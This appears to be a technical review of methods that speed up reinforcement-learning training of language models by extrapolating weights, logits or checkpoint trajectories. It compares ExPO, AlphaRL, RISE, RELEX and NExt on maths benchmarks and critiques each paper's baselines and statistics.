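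Extrapolating beyond the end of a run can still improve performance on a task for which the run wasn't optimized. The model AlphaRL forecast after 60% of training on Kuhn poker won 64% of its games, compared with 65% for the fully trained model. On MATH-500, the forecast from the same point scored 81% and the fully trained model 77%. The run's stopping point was based on poker rewards, so there was no reason for it to be the best one for mathematics.

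A search over several targets, like the one Zheng and colleagues used to choose α for ExPO, would show whether the early forecasts fell short because they didn't go far enough or because they went in the wrong direction. If a higher target raised a forecast made from the first 10% of the run to the fully trained model's score, only the distance was wrong. If no target reached that score, the first 10% didn't contain enough information about the rest of the run.

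## What can be done with only two checkpoints?

AlphaRL needs several checkpoints and an accuracy score for each. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method. They took two checkpoints from one run, assumed the run would continue in a straight line, and extrapolated to a later point. They did this with the weights and, separately, with the outputs. Below, *a* is the extrapolation ratio measured from the earlier checkpoint, and β is the strength of a KL penalty.

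### Extrapolating the weights

Weight extrapolation uses the same arithmetic as ExPO, but both checkpoints come from one RL run, so each value of *a* corresponds to a specific future step. With checkpoints from steps t0 and t1, the result is meant to approximate the weights at step t0 + a(t1 − t0).

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which they trained with GRPO on maths problems. Extrapolating from steps 0 and 300, they got the best result at a ratio of 3, which corresponds to step 900. The extrapolated model solved nearly 36% of the AIME24 competition problems, and extrapolating further lowered the score. They report that weight extrapolation could replace up to 600 training steps without performing worse than real training.

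They recommend taking t1 from the last step the user's budget allows and t0 from 20% to 30% of the way to t1, which avoids the unstable beginning of the run. The choice of t0 made little difference in their tests. The ratio mattered much more, and its best value depended on the task, so a user has to try several on held-out problems.

Extrapolation produces an ordinary model. Building it takes one pass over the weights, and the model runs at the usual speed and can be trained further.

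### Extrapolating the outputs

Logit extrapolation leaves both checkpoints as they are and combines their outputs as they write. At each position, both models read the same text and produce a logit for every possible next token. The combined logits are

l = l₀ + a(l₁ − l₀)

The sampler picks a token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text, and both models read the longer text.

A logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token at that position. Adding logits therefore means multiplying probabilities, and the constants disappear when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

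π_a ∝ π₀^(1−a) · π₁^a = π₀ · (π₁/π₀)^a

Each token starts from its old probability and gets the change between the checkpoints, as a ratio, raised to the power *a*.

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, X and Y, and the earlier checkpoint gives X a probability of 0.2 while the later one gives it 0.4. At a ratio of 2, X gets 0.4²/0.2 = 0.8 and Y gets 0.6²/0.8 = 0.45. Rescaled, these are 0.64 and 0.36, so X is now the more likely token, although both checkpoints gave Y the higher probability. Lowering the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model's output less random, would instead make X less likely. Halving the later model's temperature squares its probabilities before rescaling, which reduces X from 0.4 to 0.31.

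The formula can also exaggerate tiny changes. If a token's probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.001, perhaps by chance, a ratio of 3 multiplies the original probability by 1,000 and gives 0.1 before rescaling. A token that neither model would normally produce can appear regularly.

Weight and logit extrapolation would give the same result if the logits changed linearly along the line through the two checkpoints' weights. If the logits also have a quadratic term of size c, the two methods differ by c·a(a − 1), where a is the extrapolation ratio. The difference is 0.24c at a ratio of 1.2 and 6c at a ratio of 3, so the choice of method hardly matters for short extrapolations but may matter a lot for long ones.

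The main disadvantage of logit extrapolation is that both models have to be in memory and process every token for as long as anyone uses the result. It also doesn't produce a single set of weights that can be trained further.

### Logit extrapolation as a weaker KL penalty

For ExPO, the effect was roughly that of dividing the KL penalty β by the extrapolation ratio. With logits, the relation follows directly from putting the target of RLHF and DPO for a reward R, π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(R/β), into the extrapolation formula:

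π₀^(1−a) · π₁^a ∝ π₀ · exp(aR/β)

This is the target for a penalty of β/a. In the two-token example, suppose X earns a reward of 1 and Y earns nothing. A penalty of about 1.02 raises X's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, and half that penalty, about 0.51, raises it from 0.2 to 0.64.

In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this identity to try different penalties without retraining. They tested ratios including 2, 5 and 10, and found that the combined models behaved much like models trained with the corresponding penalty. At a ratio of 10, however, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model began making grammatical errors while refusing to explain how to fake a credit card. Combining weights instead of logits avoided having to run two models but performed worse.

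The identity is exact only for the probabilities of whole answers. Applying it token by token is an approximation, because it ignores what can happen later in the answer. Suppose the starting model opens with A or B equally often. A leads to only one answer, while B leads to a good answer or a bad one with equal probability. Suppose also that training multiplies the probability of A's answer by 2, B's good answer by 3 and B's bad answer by 1, before rescaling. The trained model still opens with B half the time, so extrapolating token by token leaves the probability of B at 50%. But halving the penalty would square the factors to 4, 9 and 1. The model would then open with B 56% of the time, because B's two factors average 5 while A's is 4.

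A bigger obstacle to applying the identity to the runs of Wang and colleagues is that they used no KL penalty. Without one, the best model gives only right answers, and halving a penalty of zero changes nothing. A run that stops early may still resemble one with a penalty. Under an idealized algorithm called natural policy gradient, a model choosing among fixed answers passes through exactly the distributions that are optimal under a KL penalty, with β shrinking as training goes on. GRPO follows a different rule, so for RLVR the identity gives a helpful picture of what logit extrapolation does but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

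### Going past the point where training degrades

Wang and colleagues tested logit extrapolation on AIME24, AIME25, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and report gains of up to 3 percentage points over standard RL. On LiveCodeBench the score rose from 17.86% to 19.76%, even though the RL data was all mathematics. Their explanation is that extrapolation avoids the problems of long RL runs, in which the model eventually overfits or its entropy collapses, meaning that it becomes so sure of each next token that it stops exploring. Extrapolation continues in the direction training took before these problems appeared.

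This is plausible, since the weights also stopped moving linearly near entropy collapse, but Wang and colleagues don't establish which came first. If the steady growth of the logits causes entropy collapse, extrapolating the logits far enough should cause it too, even without more training. Measuring the extrapolated model's entropy at increasing ratios would show whether it avoids collapse or only reaches it later.

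Logit extrapolation also uses twice the computation per token in this comparison. A fairer baseline would give the trained model the same amount of computation, for example by sampling two answers and choosing between them. It would also try several temperatures, because part of the gain might come from choosing high-probability tokens more often. Still, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports better reasoning from amplifying the difference in log-probability between a base model and its RL-trained version during generation. It lists the need for two models as a main limitation.

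The LiveCodeBench scores for standard RL differ between the logit experiment and the training experiments below, although the paper describes a single evaluation procedure. This is most likely because the scores come from different checkpoints. Wang and colleagues took some checkpoints from public projects such as DeepScaleR, and the training experiments compare models at fixed step counts. Because the scores differ, the logit gain of 1.9 points can't be added to the gains below or ranked against them.

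### Returning to training between jumps

Weight extrapolation goes wrong when the jump is too long. Periodic re-grounding, which the first version of the paper calls RL-Extra, makes many shorter jumps with some real training before each. It trains for m steps, extrapolates n steps further along the line those m steps followed, and repeats from the new weights.

With m = 20 and n = 100, each cycle moves the weights six times as far as its training alone did. Each jump soon becomes small relative to the steps already completed. The first goes from step 20 to a nominal step 120, a ratio of 6, and the ninth goes from 980 to 1,080, a ratio of 1.1.

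The update rule printed in the first version would extrapolate from the last training step alone. That can't be how the method works in practice, because single steps are almost entirely noise. In the later description, the 20 steps establish a direction before the jump, which implies that the method extrapolates along the line from the start of the training burst to its end.

Wang and colleagues compared re-grounding with standard GRPO after 200, 400, 800 and 1,200 real RL steps. In the first version of their paper, they stated that re-grounding won on every benchmark at every budget. In the current version, it loses on LiveCodeBench at 200 and 1,200 steps. It wins there at 400 and 800 steps, so the losses don't suggest that it gets steadily worse at code. They may be due to chance, since the paper's compute accounts list only four re-grounding runs, one per budget.

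The schedule also varied by budget. Three budgets used 100 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, while the 400-step budget used 300 and 600. If Wang and colleagues tried several schedules and kept the best, re-grounding had an advantage that standard RL didn't.

The largest speedup, 6.1 times, is a ratio of RL steps. With the 20-and-100 schedule, the model passed 38% on AIME24 after 180 real steps, while standard RL needed 1,100. The first version calls this a wall-clock speedup, which may be roughly right. RL steps take longer as answers get longer, but the 180 real steps are spread along the whole path, so they include both quick early steps and slow late ones. The 6.1 figure doesn't include the work of finding the schedule.

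The speedup falls quickly for a slightly higher target. To reach 40%, re-grounding with the 100-and-100 schedule took 900 real steps, a speedup of 1.6, so standard RL must have taken about 1,440. Each extrapolated step therefore replaced about 0.6 or 0.7 of a real step, compared with about one real step under the 20-and-100 schedule and the 38% target. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the two targets are less than one problem apart.

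### What re-grounding corrects

In the drift-plus-noise picture, splitting a jump into parts doesn't reduce the noise. Nine bursts of 20 steps, each stretched sixfold, cover as much drift as 1,080 real steps. If each step adds noise with variance σ², the total noise variance is 9 × 6² × 20σ² = 6,480σ², six times that of 1,080 real steps. Training for 180 steps without interruption and then making one sixfold jump gives the same variance, 6² × 180σ². If re-grounding beats a single jump of the same total length, it must be because each burst measures the gradient from a new position and can correct the direction.

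By the same calculation, training for 180 steps at six times the learning rate would also give the same drift and noise. Wang and colleagues argue that a higher learning rate fails because it amplifies noisy updates, and they found that raising it from 0.000001 to 0.00001 cut AIME24 accuracy from 42% to 32%. But extrapolation amplifies noise too, and they raised the rate tenfold, whereas the fastest extrapolation schedule stretched its updates sixfold. Training for 180 steps at six times the usual rate, with a lower rate at the end to reduce the noise, would better test whether re-grounding does anything a well-tuned learning rate can't.

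### Using the extrapolated model as a teacher

*RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) uses the extrapolated model only as a teacher for the model in training, the student. The method addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit. On-policy distillation gives each token a separate signal but needs a good teacher, which RISE builds from the student's recent progress.

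Each iteration has four steps:

1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt in a batch, and a GRPO update moves its weights from θ to θ′.
2. Extrapolating from an older set of weights, the anchor, through θ′ gives the teacher. The ratio starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to 1 by the end of training.
3. The student trains on the same answers again, this time to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.
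4. The anchor moves towards the student's new weights.

The teacher can come from extrapolating either weights or logits. The weight version builds a third model and runs it during distillation. The logit version needs only the outputs of θ′ and the anchor, which it computes once per iteration for the 100 most likely tokens at each position. Either way, the finished student is a single model that takes the usual amount of compute to run.

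The distillation loss shows what the teacher asks for. For a student π and a ratio *a*,

KL(π‖teacher) = a·KL(π‖π_θ′) − (a − 1)·KL(π‖π_anchor) + constant

To reduce this, the student has to stay near θ′ while moving away from the anchor. (In practice, RISE uses a related measure that is numerically safer because it has an upper limit.) In the two-token example, a student whose probability for X had gone from 0.2 to 0.4 would get a target of about 0.45. A token whose probability relative to the others hadn't changed would get almost no push.

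The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is for a variant that skips distillation and continues training from the extrapolated weights after every GRPO update.

| Model | Before RL | GRPO | RISE, logits | RISE, weights | Extrapolated weights, no distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.2 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.6 |
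| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.7 | 28.0 | 29.2 | 28.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, maths and science data | 23.8 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 44.8 | not tested |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 27.7 | 47.6 | 56.4 | 53.7 | not tested |

RISE beat GRPO in every row, though only barely for the weight version on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Over three random seeds, RISE averaged 62.4 to GRPO's 60.1 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 49.6 to 45.1 on Qwen3-1.7B, with standard deviations of 0.4 or less. RISE also helped a 3-billion-parameter model with multi-turn tasks. The model's success rate in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, rose from 75.0% with GRPO to 84.4% with weight-based RISE.

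The gains don't seem to come only from making the model more confident in answers it already favoured. With logit-based RISE, Qwen3-1.7B's chance of solving an AIME24 problem at least once in 16 attempts rose by 9.6 points, more than the 6.3-point rise in its average accuracy. The 16-attempt success rate fell in only one case, by 0.6 points on AIME25, when logit-based RISE was used on the larger model.

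Some of the improvement comes from extra training, since RISE makes two passes over each batch of answers. When Li and colleagues gave GRPO a second pass, it reached 47.3 on Qwen3-1.7B and 60.5 on Qwen3-8B. The second pass therefore accounts for about 40% of RISE's gain on the smaller model and a fifth on the larger one. RISE also takes 1.3 to 1.6 times as long per iteration. On a coding benchmark, it reached GRPO's final score at step 50 instead of step 90, but if each step took 1.6 times as long, it saved about a tenth of the time.

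### Why the anchor matters so much

For the Qwen models, the anchor is a moving average that shifts a tenth of the way towards the student after each iteration. If the student moves steadily, the anchor trails the updated student by about ten iterations, so a ratio of 1.2 puts the teacher about two iterations ahead of the student. If the anchor is the previous checkpoint, the same ratio puts the teacher a fifth of an iteration ahead.

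The lag also makes the direction less noisy. If updates consist of drift plus noise, the moving average adds up about ten iterations of drift but only 2.3 times the noise of one, so the ratio of drift to noise is 4.4 times that of a single update. This may be the source of the teacher's useful information. RISE uses no data beyond what GRPO has, but it can evaluate a token in the current answer using what the model learned from many earlier answers.

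The results for Qwen3-1.7B fit this well. Logit-based RISE scored 46.2 with the previous checkpoint as the anchor, less than GRPO with a second pass, and 50.2 with the moving average. But OLMo scored higher with the previous checkpoint (56.4) than with the moving average (50.1). Li and colleagues suggest this is because OLMo's individual updates are already large and stable. They chose the better anchor for each model using the same benchmarks they report. OLMo's gain of 8.8 points, the largest in the table, would have been 2.5 with the moving average.

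They also cite the simple shape of their GRPO runs as a reason to trust extrapolation. One direction accounted for 68.2% of the variance of the updates, and three accounted for about 87%. By the earlier calculation, a random walk measured from its starting point would have 81% of its variance in one direction and 93% in three. These figures are no evidence that the path is predictable, so the evidence for RISE has to come from its scores.

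### Teaching compared with jumping

Li and colleagues conclude from the variant without distillation that the gain comes from distillation rather than from taking a longer step. Their experiment supports this for small jumps during training. Such jumps would amount to raising the learning rate by at most 20% if the anchor is the previous checkpoint, and they act like extra momentum if it is the moving average. Neither change is likely to make a large difference.

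The experiment is weaker evidence about a single jump at the end of a run, which is what weight extrapolation normally means. Li and colleagues also tried this on saved GRPO checkpoints of Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 100 and 200, extrapolating from the starting checkpoint by a ratio of up to 1.2 raised AIME24 accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Full training with weight-based RISE raised it by 2.9 points over GRPO, and logit-based RISE by 6.3. On this one small benchmark, a jump that needs no training did about as well as weight-based RISE. Applying the same jump to the final GRPO checkpoints and scoring the results on all six benchmarks would show how much of RISE's advantage remains.

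## Is a straight line enough, or is a learned curve better?

Two methods from the spring of 2026 use checkpoints from the whole early part of a run, rather than just two, to predict where training will go. RELEX, which Wei and colleagues published in May, extends a straight line. NExt, which Chen and colleagues published in April, trains a small neural network to predict how the path will bend. Wei and colleagues discuss NExt but did not include it in their experiments, so the evidence for each method comes from comparisons with older methods and from tests of its separate parts.

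### How RELEX draws its line

RELEX handles each tensor separately. Suppose a tensor has two weights and the observation window contains four checkpoints. The updates below are in units of 0.0000001.

| Step | Update | Distance along the trajectory direction | Distance at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (34, 38) | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | (68, 76) | 100 | 20 |
| 30 | (160, 120) | 200 | 0 |
| 40 | (206, 142) | 250 | −10 |

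SVD of the four stacked updates gives a trajectory direction of (0.8, 0.6). The distance along it at step 10 is 0.8 × 34 + 0.6 × 38 = 50. The best line through the four distances is

distance = 7 × step − 25

with an R² of 0.98. At step 100 the line gives 675, so the predicted update is 675 × (0.8, 0.6) = (540, 405). RELEX adds this to the starting weights and repeats the procedure for every other tensor.

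Extending a straight line from the start through the last checkpoint would instead give 2.5 × (206, 142) = (515, 355). Fitting a separate line to each weight would give (573, 361), because it also extends the small sideways movement, which grows from 10 units to 55. RELEX drops that movement, which makes the prediction better if the movement is noise but worse if the path has begun to turn.

The SVD step is a kind of averaging, because the trajectory direction is proportional to a sum of the observed updates weighted by the distances in the table (50, 100, 200 and 250). Later checkpoints count for more, and some of the noise cancels. If the fitted lines stretched every tensor by the same factor, RELEX would be ExPO applied to an averaged update. The factors may be similar. When distance rises in proportion to the step number, forecasting step 500 from step 75 stretches every tensor by 500/75,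 or about 6.7, and the factor differs only where a fitted line misses the origin. ExPO on averaged checkpoints, with one factor for the whole model, would therefore be a useful control, but Wei and colleagues don't report it.

The calculation takes little compute, but storing a checkpoint from every step takes a lot of disk space. At two bytes per weight, 100 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 1.6 terabytes.

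### How NExt learns a curve

NExt begins with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only two thin matrices for each frozen weight matrix. At the rank Chen and colleagues used, the thin matrices for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contain 524,288 numbers in total, about 3% as many as the full matrix. LoRA suits NExt because NExt tries to predict only the rank-one part of the update, and LoRA makes that part more dominant.

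The method has five steps:

1. Train with LoRA for 150 steps and save a checkpoint every 10.
2. For each matrix at each checkpoint, compute the global difference (the change since the start) and the local difference (the change since the previous checkpoint). Where a checkpoint from 50 steps later exists, compute the change up to that point as the target. Keep the matrix rank-one part of each.
3. Train a predictor, a small neural network that takes the global and local differences and outputs the target. It predicts the column u, the row v and the size σ separately.
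4. Apply the predictor at step 150, multiply the predicted change by 1.5, and add it to the weights.
5. Train for another 100 steps.

The predictor can use both differences to detect that a run is slowing down. If a weight moves by 10, 8 and then 6 units between checkpoints, the global difference is 24 and the local one is 6. A line from the start through the last checkpoint predicts another 8 units. A predictor trained on runs where local movements shrink in this way can predict 4.

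The predictor has little training data, however. The last five of the 15 checkpoints have no target, so each matrix supplies only ten examples, although vectors of the same length share a predictor. Those examples start at step 100 or earlier, but the forecast starts at step 150, so the predictor also has to extrapolate. The final multiplication by 1.5 then extends its forecast in a straight line.

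NExt is less risky than RELEX in other ways. It keeps the whole last checkpoint and adds a change to it, whereas RELEX discards everything off the trajectory direction. The last 100 training steps can also correct a bad extrapolation.

### The 37.5% saving

Chen and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models on about 17,000 maths problems. For the two larger models, the scores below are averages over five benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, Minerva and an easier version of OlymMATH). For the two smaller models, they are averages over AMC and Minerva. Where a cell has two scores, the first is for ordinary training of all weights and the second is for LoRA. RL-Extra is Wang and colleagues' periodic re-grounding method.

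| Model | Before RL | GRPO, 250 steps | GRPO, 400 steps | AlphaRL, 250 steps | RL-Extra, 250 steps | NExt, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.9 | 18.9 / 20.3 | 21.1 / 20.8 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| 3B | 23.5 | 29.5 / 27.3 | 30.7 / 29.4 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| 7B | 19.1 | 23.1 / 22.1 | 24.0 / 23.5 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| 14B | 20.8 | 26.3 / 25.8 | 27.7 / 27.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 28.3 |

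With 250 steps, NExt slightly outperformed 400 steps of GRPO on every model, a saving of 37.5%. Training time for the 3-billion-parameter model on four A800 GPUs fell by about the same proportion, from 18.7 hours to 11.7, so the SVD and the predictor added very little time. NExt also beat 400 steps of two other algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++, on the two smaller models. On the two halves of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, its averages were within 0.7 points of those for 400 steps of GRPO.

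NExt beat the better GRPO run by 1.1 to 2.0 points at an equal number of steps. The jump alone gave less consistent results. After 150 real steps and the jump, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 29.1, more than it scored after 250 steps of LoRA training and almost as much as after 400. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 18.8, less than the 20.3 it scored after 250 steps of LoRA training.

These results support the procedure as a whole, but they don't show that the curve causes the improvement. Chen and colleagues removed LoRA, the global difference and the local difference one at a time, and each removal lowered the final scores. Without LoRA, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 28.7, below the 29.5 it reached with the same number of ordinary GRPO steps. But they did not replace the predictor with a straight line while keeping LoRA, the 1.5 factor and the final 100 steps. AlphaRL and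 RL-Extra use straight lines but differ from NExt in several other ways, so comparing them with NExt doesn't isolate the effect of the curve either.

On three of the four models, both of those methods also scored below ordinary GRPO trained for the same 250 steps, so they didn't speed up training there, though their own papers report large speedups. Either the methods don't transfer to these models or their settings were wrong for them. Chen and colleagues don't report searching for better settings.

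### RELEX against the older methods

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models on MATH with GRPO for 500 steps. The extrapolation methods could use only the first 75 steps, or the first 100 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Each cell below gives the MATH score, then the average over MATH and five sets of competition problems. The step-100 row has only MATH scores and comes from a separate test in which RELEX observed 75 steps of each run.

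| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2 / 19.1 | 64.0 / 26.2 | 73.9 / 30.8 |
| RELEX forecast of step 100 | 67.8 | 79.6 | 83.7 |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9 / 25.0 | 79.2 / 36.7 | 81.8 / 40.7 |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 / 26.3 | 80.7 / 36.6 | 85.0 / 41.5 |
| ExPO | 67.7 / 27.2 | 82.7 / 39.8 | 85.5 / 41.7 |
| Weight extrapolation | 70.4 / 28.3 | 82.8 / 40.3 | 87.2 / 43.7 |
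| RELEX | 71.6 / 30.0 | 85.6 / 43.0 | 87.4 / 46.2 |
| Full RLVR | 71.5 / 28.4 | 85.5 / 42.3 | 88.5 / 47.1 |

RELEX had the best MATH score and the best average of the extrapolation methods on all three models. It matched full training on the two smaller models and came within about a point on the largest. On the smallest model, its average was higher than full training's, but this lead is less reliable than it seems because more than four fifths of it comes from three contests with 30 problems each.

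The main comparison omits the score of the last observed checkpoint, which is what the user would have without extrapolating. Wei and colleagues plot that score but don't list it. The closest listed scores are for the forecasts of step 100, shortly after the 75-step window, which already achieve 72% to 84% of RELEX's final improvement on MATH. Extrapolating further added 3.8 points for the smallest model, 6.0 for the middle one and 3.7 for the largest. Those gains are useful and take almost no computation, but they are much smaller than the full improvement over the base model.

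The same figures are a reason to doubt the baselines. On the smallest model, ExPO and AlphaRL did no better than the step-100 forecast, and logit extrapolation did almost 3 points worse. ExPO with α = 0 returns the last checkpoint, so a search over α on held-out problems should rarely pick a model much worse than that checkpoint.

As Wei and colleagues describe it, weight extrapolation uses the base model and one intermediate checkpoint, so it has the same formula as ExPO, although the two have separate rows in the table. In that formula, forecasting step 500 from step 75 means setting α to about 5.7. If both methods start from the base model, the 2.7-point gap between them on the smallest model must come from the choice of α. That gap is larger than RELEX's 1.2-point lead over weight extrapolation. The paper doesn't report which α it used for ExPO or any search for the best value.

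RELEX's scores in the main comparison, however, benefited from the choice of window length. Wei and colleagues tried four lengths, and the main comparison uses the one with the highest MATH score at step 500 for each model. Averaged over all four windows, RELEX scored 70.9, 84.6 and 86.7 at that step, compared with 70.4, 82.8 and 87.2 for weight extrapolation. On these averages, RELEX clearly leads on only one of the three models, though this comparison mixes windows of different lengths.

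### Changing one part of RELEX at a time

The ablations are better evidence on whether a line is enough, because they change one part of the method and keep the run and the window fixed. Wei and colleagues ran them on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a 75-step window. The table gives MATH scores for forecasts of five later steps.

| Variant | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
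| RELEX | 67.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Separate line for each weight | 67.4 | 68.5 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| Five directions | 67.0 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| Ten directions | 67.4 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Cubic polynomial | 66.9 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Neural network | 67.2 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.1 |

At every step, projecting onto one direction scored higher than fitting a line to each weight separately, by 0.7 points on average. Wei and colleagues attribute RELEX's success to the noise that this projection removes. But the lines fitted without projection still reached 70.7 at step 500, so most of the forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on removing the noise.

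A later measurement may explain why the noise does so little harm. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared released updates with random weight changes of the same size. Measured by KL divergence, updates from RLVR changed the models' outputs 388 to 1,508 times as much as the random changes did. If the movement that RELEX removes resembles a random change, even a large amount of it would have little effect on the answers. This is only a partial explanation, because real training noise is not completely random in direction.

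The cubic's collapse is not evidence against curves in general, and any curve that levels off would have been a fairer test. A cubic term grows by a factor of nearly 300 between step 75 and step 500, so a slight bend inside the window becomes enormous outside it. In the random-walk model, the coefficient follows a quarter of a sine wave over the window. Extending the cubic that best fits this curve puts the predicted checkpoint at step 200 about five times as far from the start as the step-75 checkpoint, and in the opposite direction. By step 500, it is 128 times as far from the start as the step-75 checkpoint.

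The neural network, a three-layer transformer, scored 0.4 points higher than the line at step 300 and 0.5 points higher at step 500, and scored lower by similar amounts at the other three steps. At step 500 it also scored higher than full training. Wei and colleagues conclude that nonlinear modelling brings no further gain, which is too strong for the longest forecast in their table. But the table doesn't show that the network is better at long range either. If two models disagree on 15% of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.55 points, which is larger than the network's lead at either step. A line is much simpler and did about as well on this run.

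Unlike NExt, this network models the distance along a fixed trajectory direction, so it can predict that a run will slow down but not that it will turn. NExt's predictor can change u and v, and therefore the direction. Testing that ability would require applying both methods to the same run, with no further training after the jump. Wei and colleagues have released their code and checkpoints, which should make the experiment much easier.

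### Would a higher learning rate do as well?

Neither paper compares extrapolation with raising the learning rate, the simplest way to move further in the same number of steps. This comparison matters most for NExt, which replaced 400 steps with 250. In the drift-plus-noise picture, a learning rate 1.6 times as high would produce the same drift in those 250 steps. Chen and colleagues trained all the weights at a rate of 0.0000005, half the rate Wei and colleagues used, so a higher rate may have been workable.

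*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares a filter for GRPO training with simply doubling the learning rate, the kind of control that is missing here. The filter increased the share of answer groups with both right and wrong answers. In runs on Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.000002 matched the filter's final accuracy to within 2 points over 24 random seeds, and the doubled rate was ahead in 22 of the 24 during the first half of training.

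Other sweeps show that this doesn't always work. In *Trust the Critic More* (2026), the same doubling made little difference by step 100, and a learning rate of 0.000004 was worse than 0.000002. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested higher learning rates on a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps on GSM8K, the model scored 45.4% at 0.000003 and 52.6% at 0.00001. At 0.00003, accuracy reached 47.8% by step 30 and then fell to 37.2%. Some runs evidently start well below their best rate and others close to it, so a sweep on one model can't replace a sweep on another.

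A higher learning rate is less likely to replace RELEX, which extends the training path nearly sevenfold to forecast step 500. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) points out that a higher rate stretches movement in every coordinate alike, including those that only move back and forth. A line fitted through 75 checkpoints averages out much of that back-and-forth movement. But training at a higher rate can change course, because it measures the gradient again after every step. A good control for RELEX would train at several higher rates and average the last few checkpoints of each run, so that both methods average out some of the noise.

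### Repeated runs and later tests

Wei and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Chen and colleagues evaluated each model eight times, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the differences between training runs. Those differences can be large. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, the gap between two training methods varied from seed to seed by 1.6 points in one comparison and 2.9 in another. By comparison, NExt's lead over the better 400-step run was at most 0.6 points, and RELEX's lead over weight extrapolation on MATH ranged from 0.2 to 2.8.

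No independent replication of either method seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers some support for their premise: it found that the outputs of released RLVR models stay close to a linear approximation around their starting weights, while those of SFT models don't. Li and colleagues cite RELEX's findings as a reason to extrapolate in RISE, but they use much shorter jumps and keep training, so RISE's gains don't test RELEX's long forecasts.

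The closest thing to an outside check is Shiromani's preregistered study of finished models, which tested whether two measurements of a released update could predict if its gains would survive at an extrapolation ratio of 1.5. The results were inconclusive. One predictor, the size of the update, was right in all three eligible cases on GSM8K and in one of five on MATH-500. The prompts were part of the problem, because in 10 of the 21 MATH-500 comparisons the trained model scored below its starting checkpoint before any extrapolation. Extrapolating further often broke the format of the answers before it affected the arithmetic, so a model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong. Shiromani also cites an anonymous conference submission in which the gains from extrapolating finished models peaked at a ratio of only 1.05 and faded by 1.5.

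## How far ahead can a run be extrapolated before the model breaks?

Extrapolating further improves a model up to some distance and then makes it worse, and that distance varies widely between experiments. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated from steps 0 and 300, accuracy peaked at a ratio of 3, near step 900. It rose and fell in the same way when they varied the later checkpoint. Their explanation is that a few hundred steps give an imperfect estimate of each weight's slope, and extrapolating further multiplies the error.

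NExt reached its limit sooner. Chen and colleagues multiplied its 50-step forecast by eight coefficients between 0.5 and 4. With coefficients up to 2.5, the extrapolated model always scored higher than the checkpoint it started from. With larger ones, the scores fluctuated and sometimes fell. Taken at face value, a coefficient of 2.5 extends the run from step 150 to step 275, a ratio of only about 1.8.

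Cai and colleagues' AlphaRL forecasts from the first 10% of a run fell short of the finished models, but none broke the model.

### RELEX up to step 1,000

The most detailed evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who combined four observation windows with seven target steps on three models. The table gives MATH scores for the six target steps common to all four windows.

| Model (before RL; after 500 real steps) | Target step | 50-step window | 75-step window | 100-step window | 125-step window |
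|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (48.2; 71.5) | 200 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 69.1 |
| | 300 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| | 400 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| | 500 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| | 750 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| | 1,000 | 66.3 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (64.0; 85.5) | 200 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| | 300 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| | 400 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 84.9 |
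| | 500 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| | 750 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| | 1,000 | 78.3 | 73.6 | 61.3 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (73.9; 88.5) | 200 | 84.9 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| | 300 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| | 400 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| | 500 | 84.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
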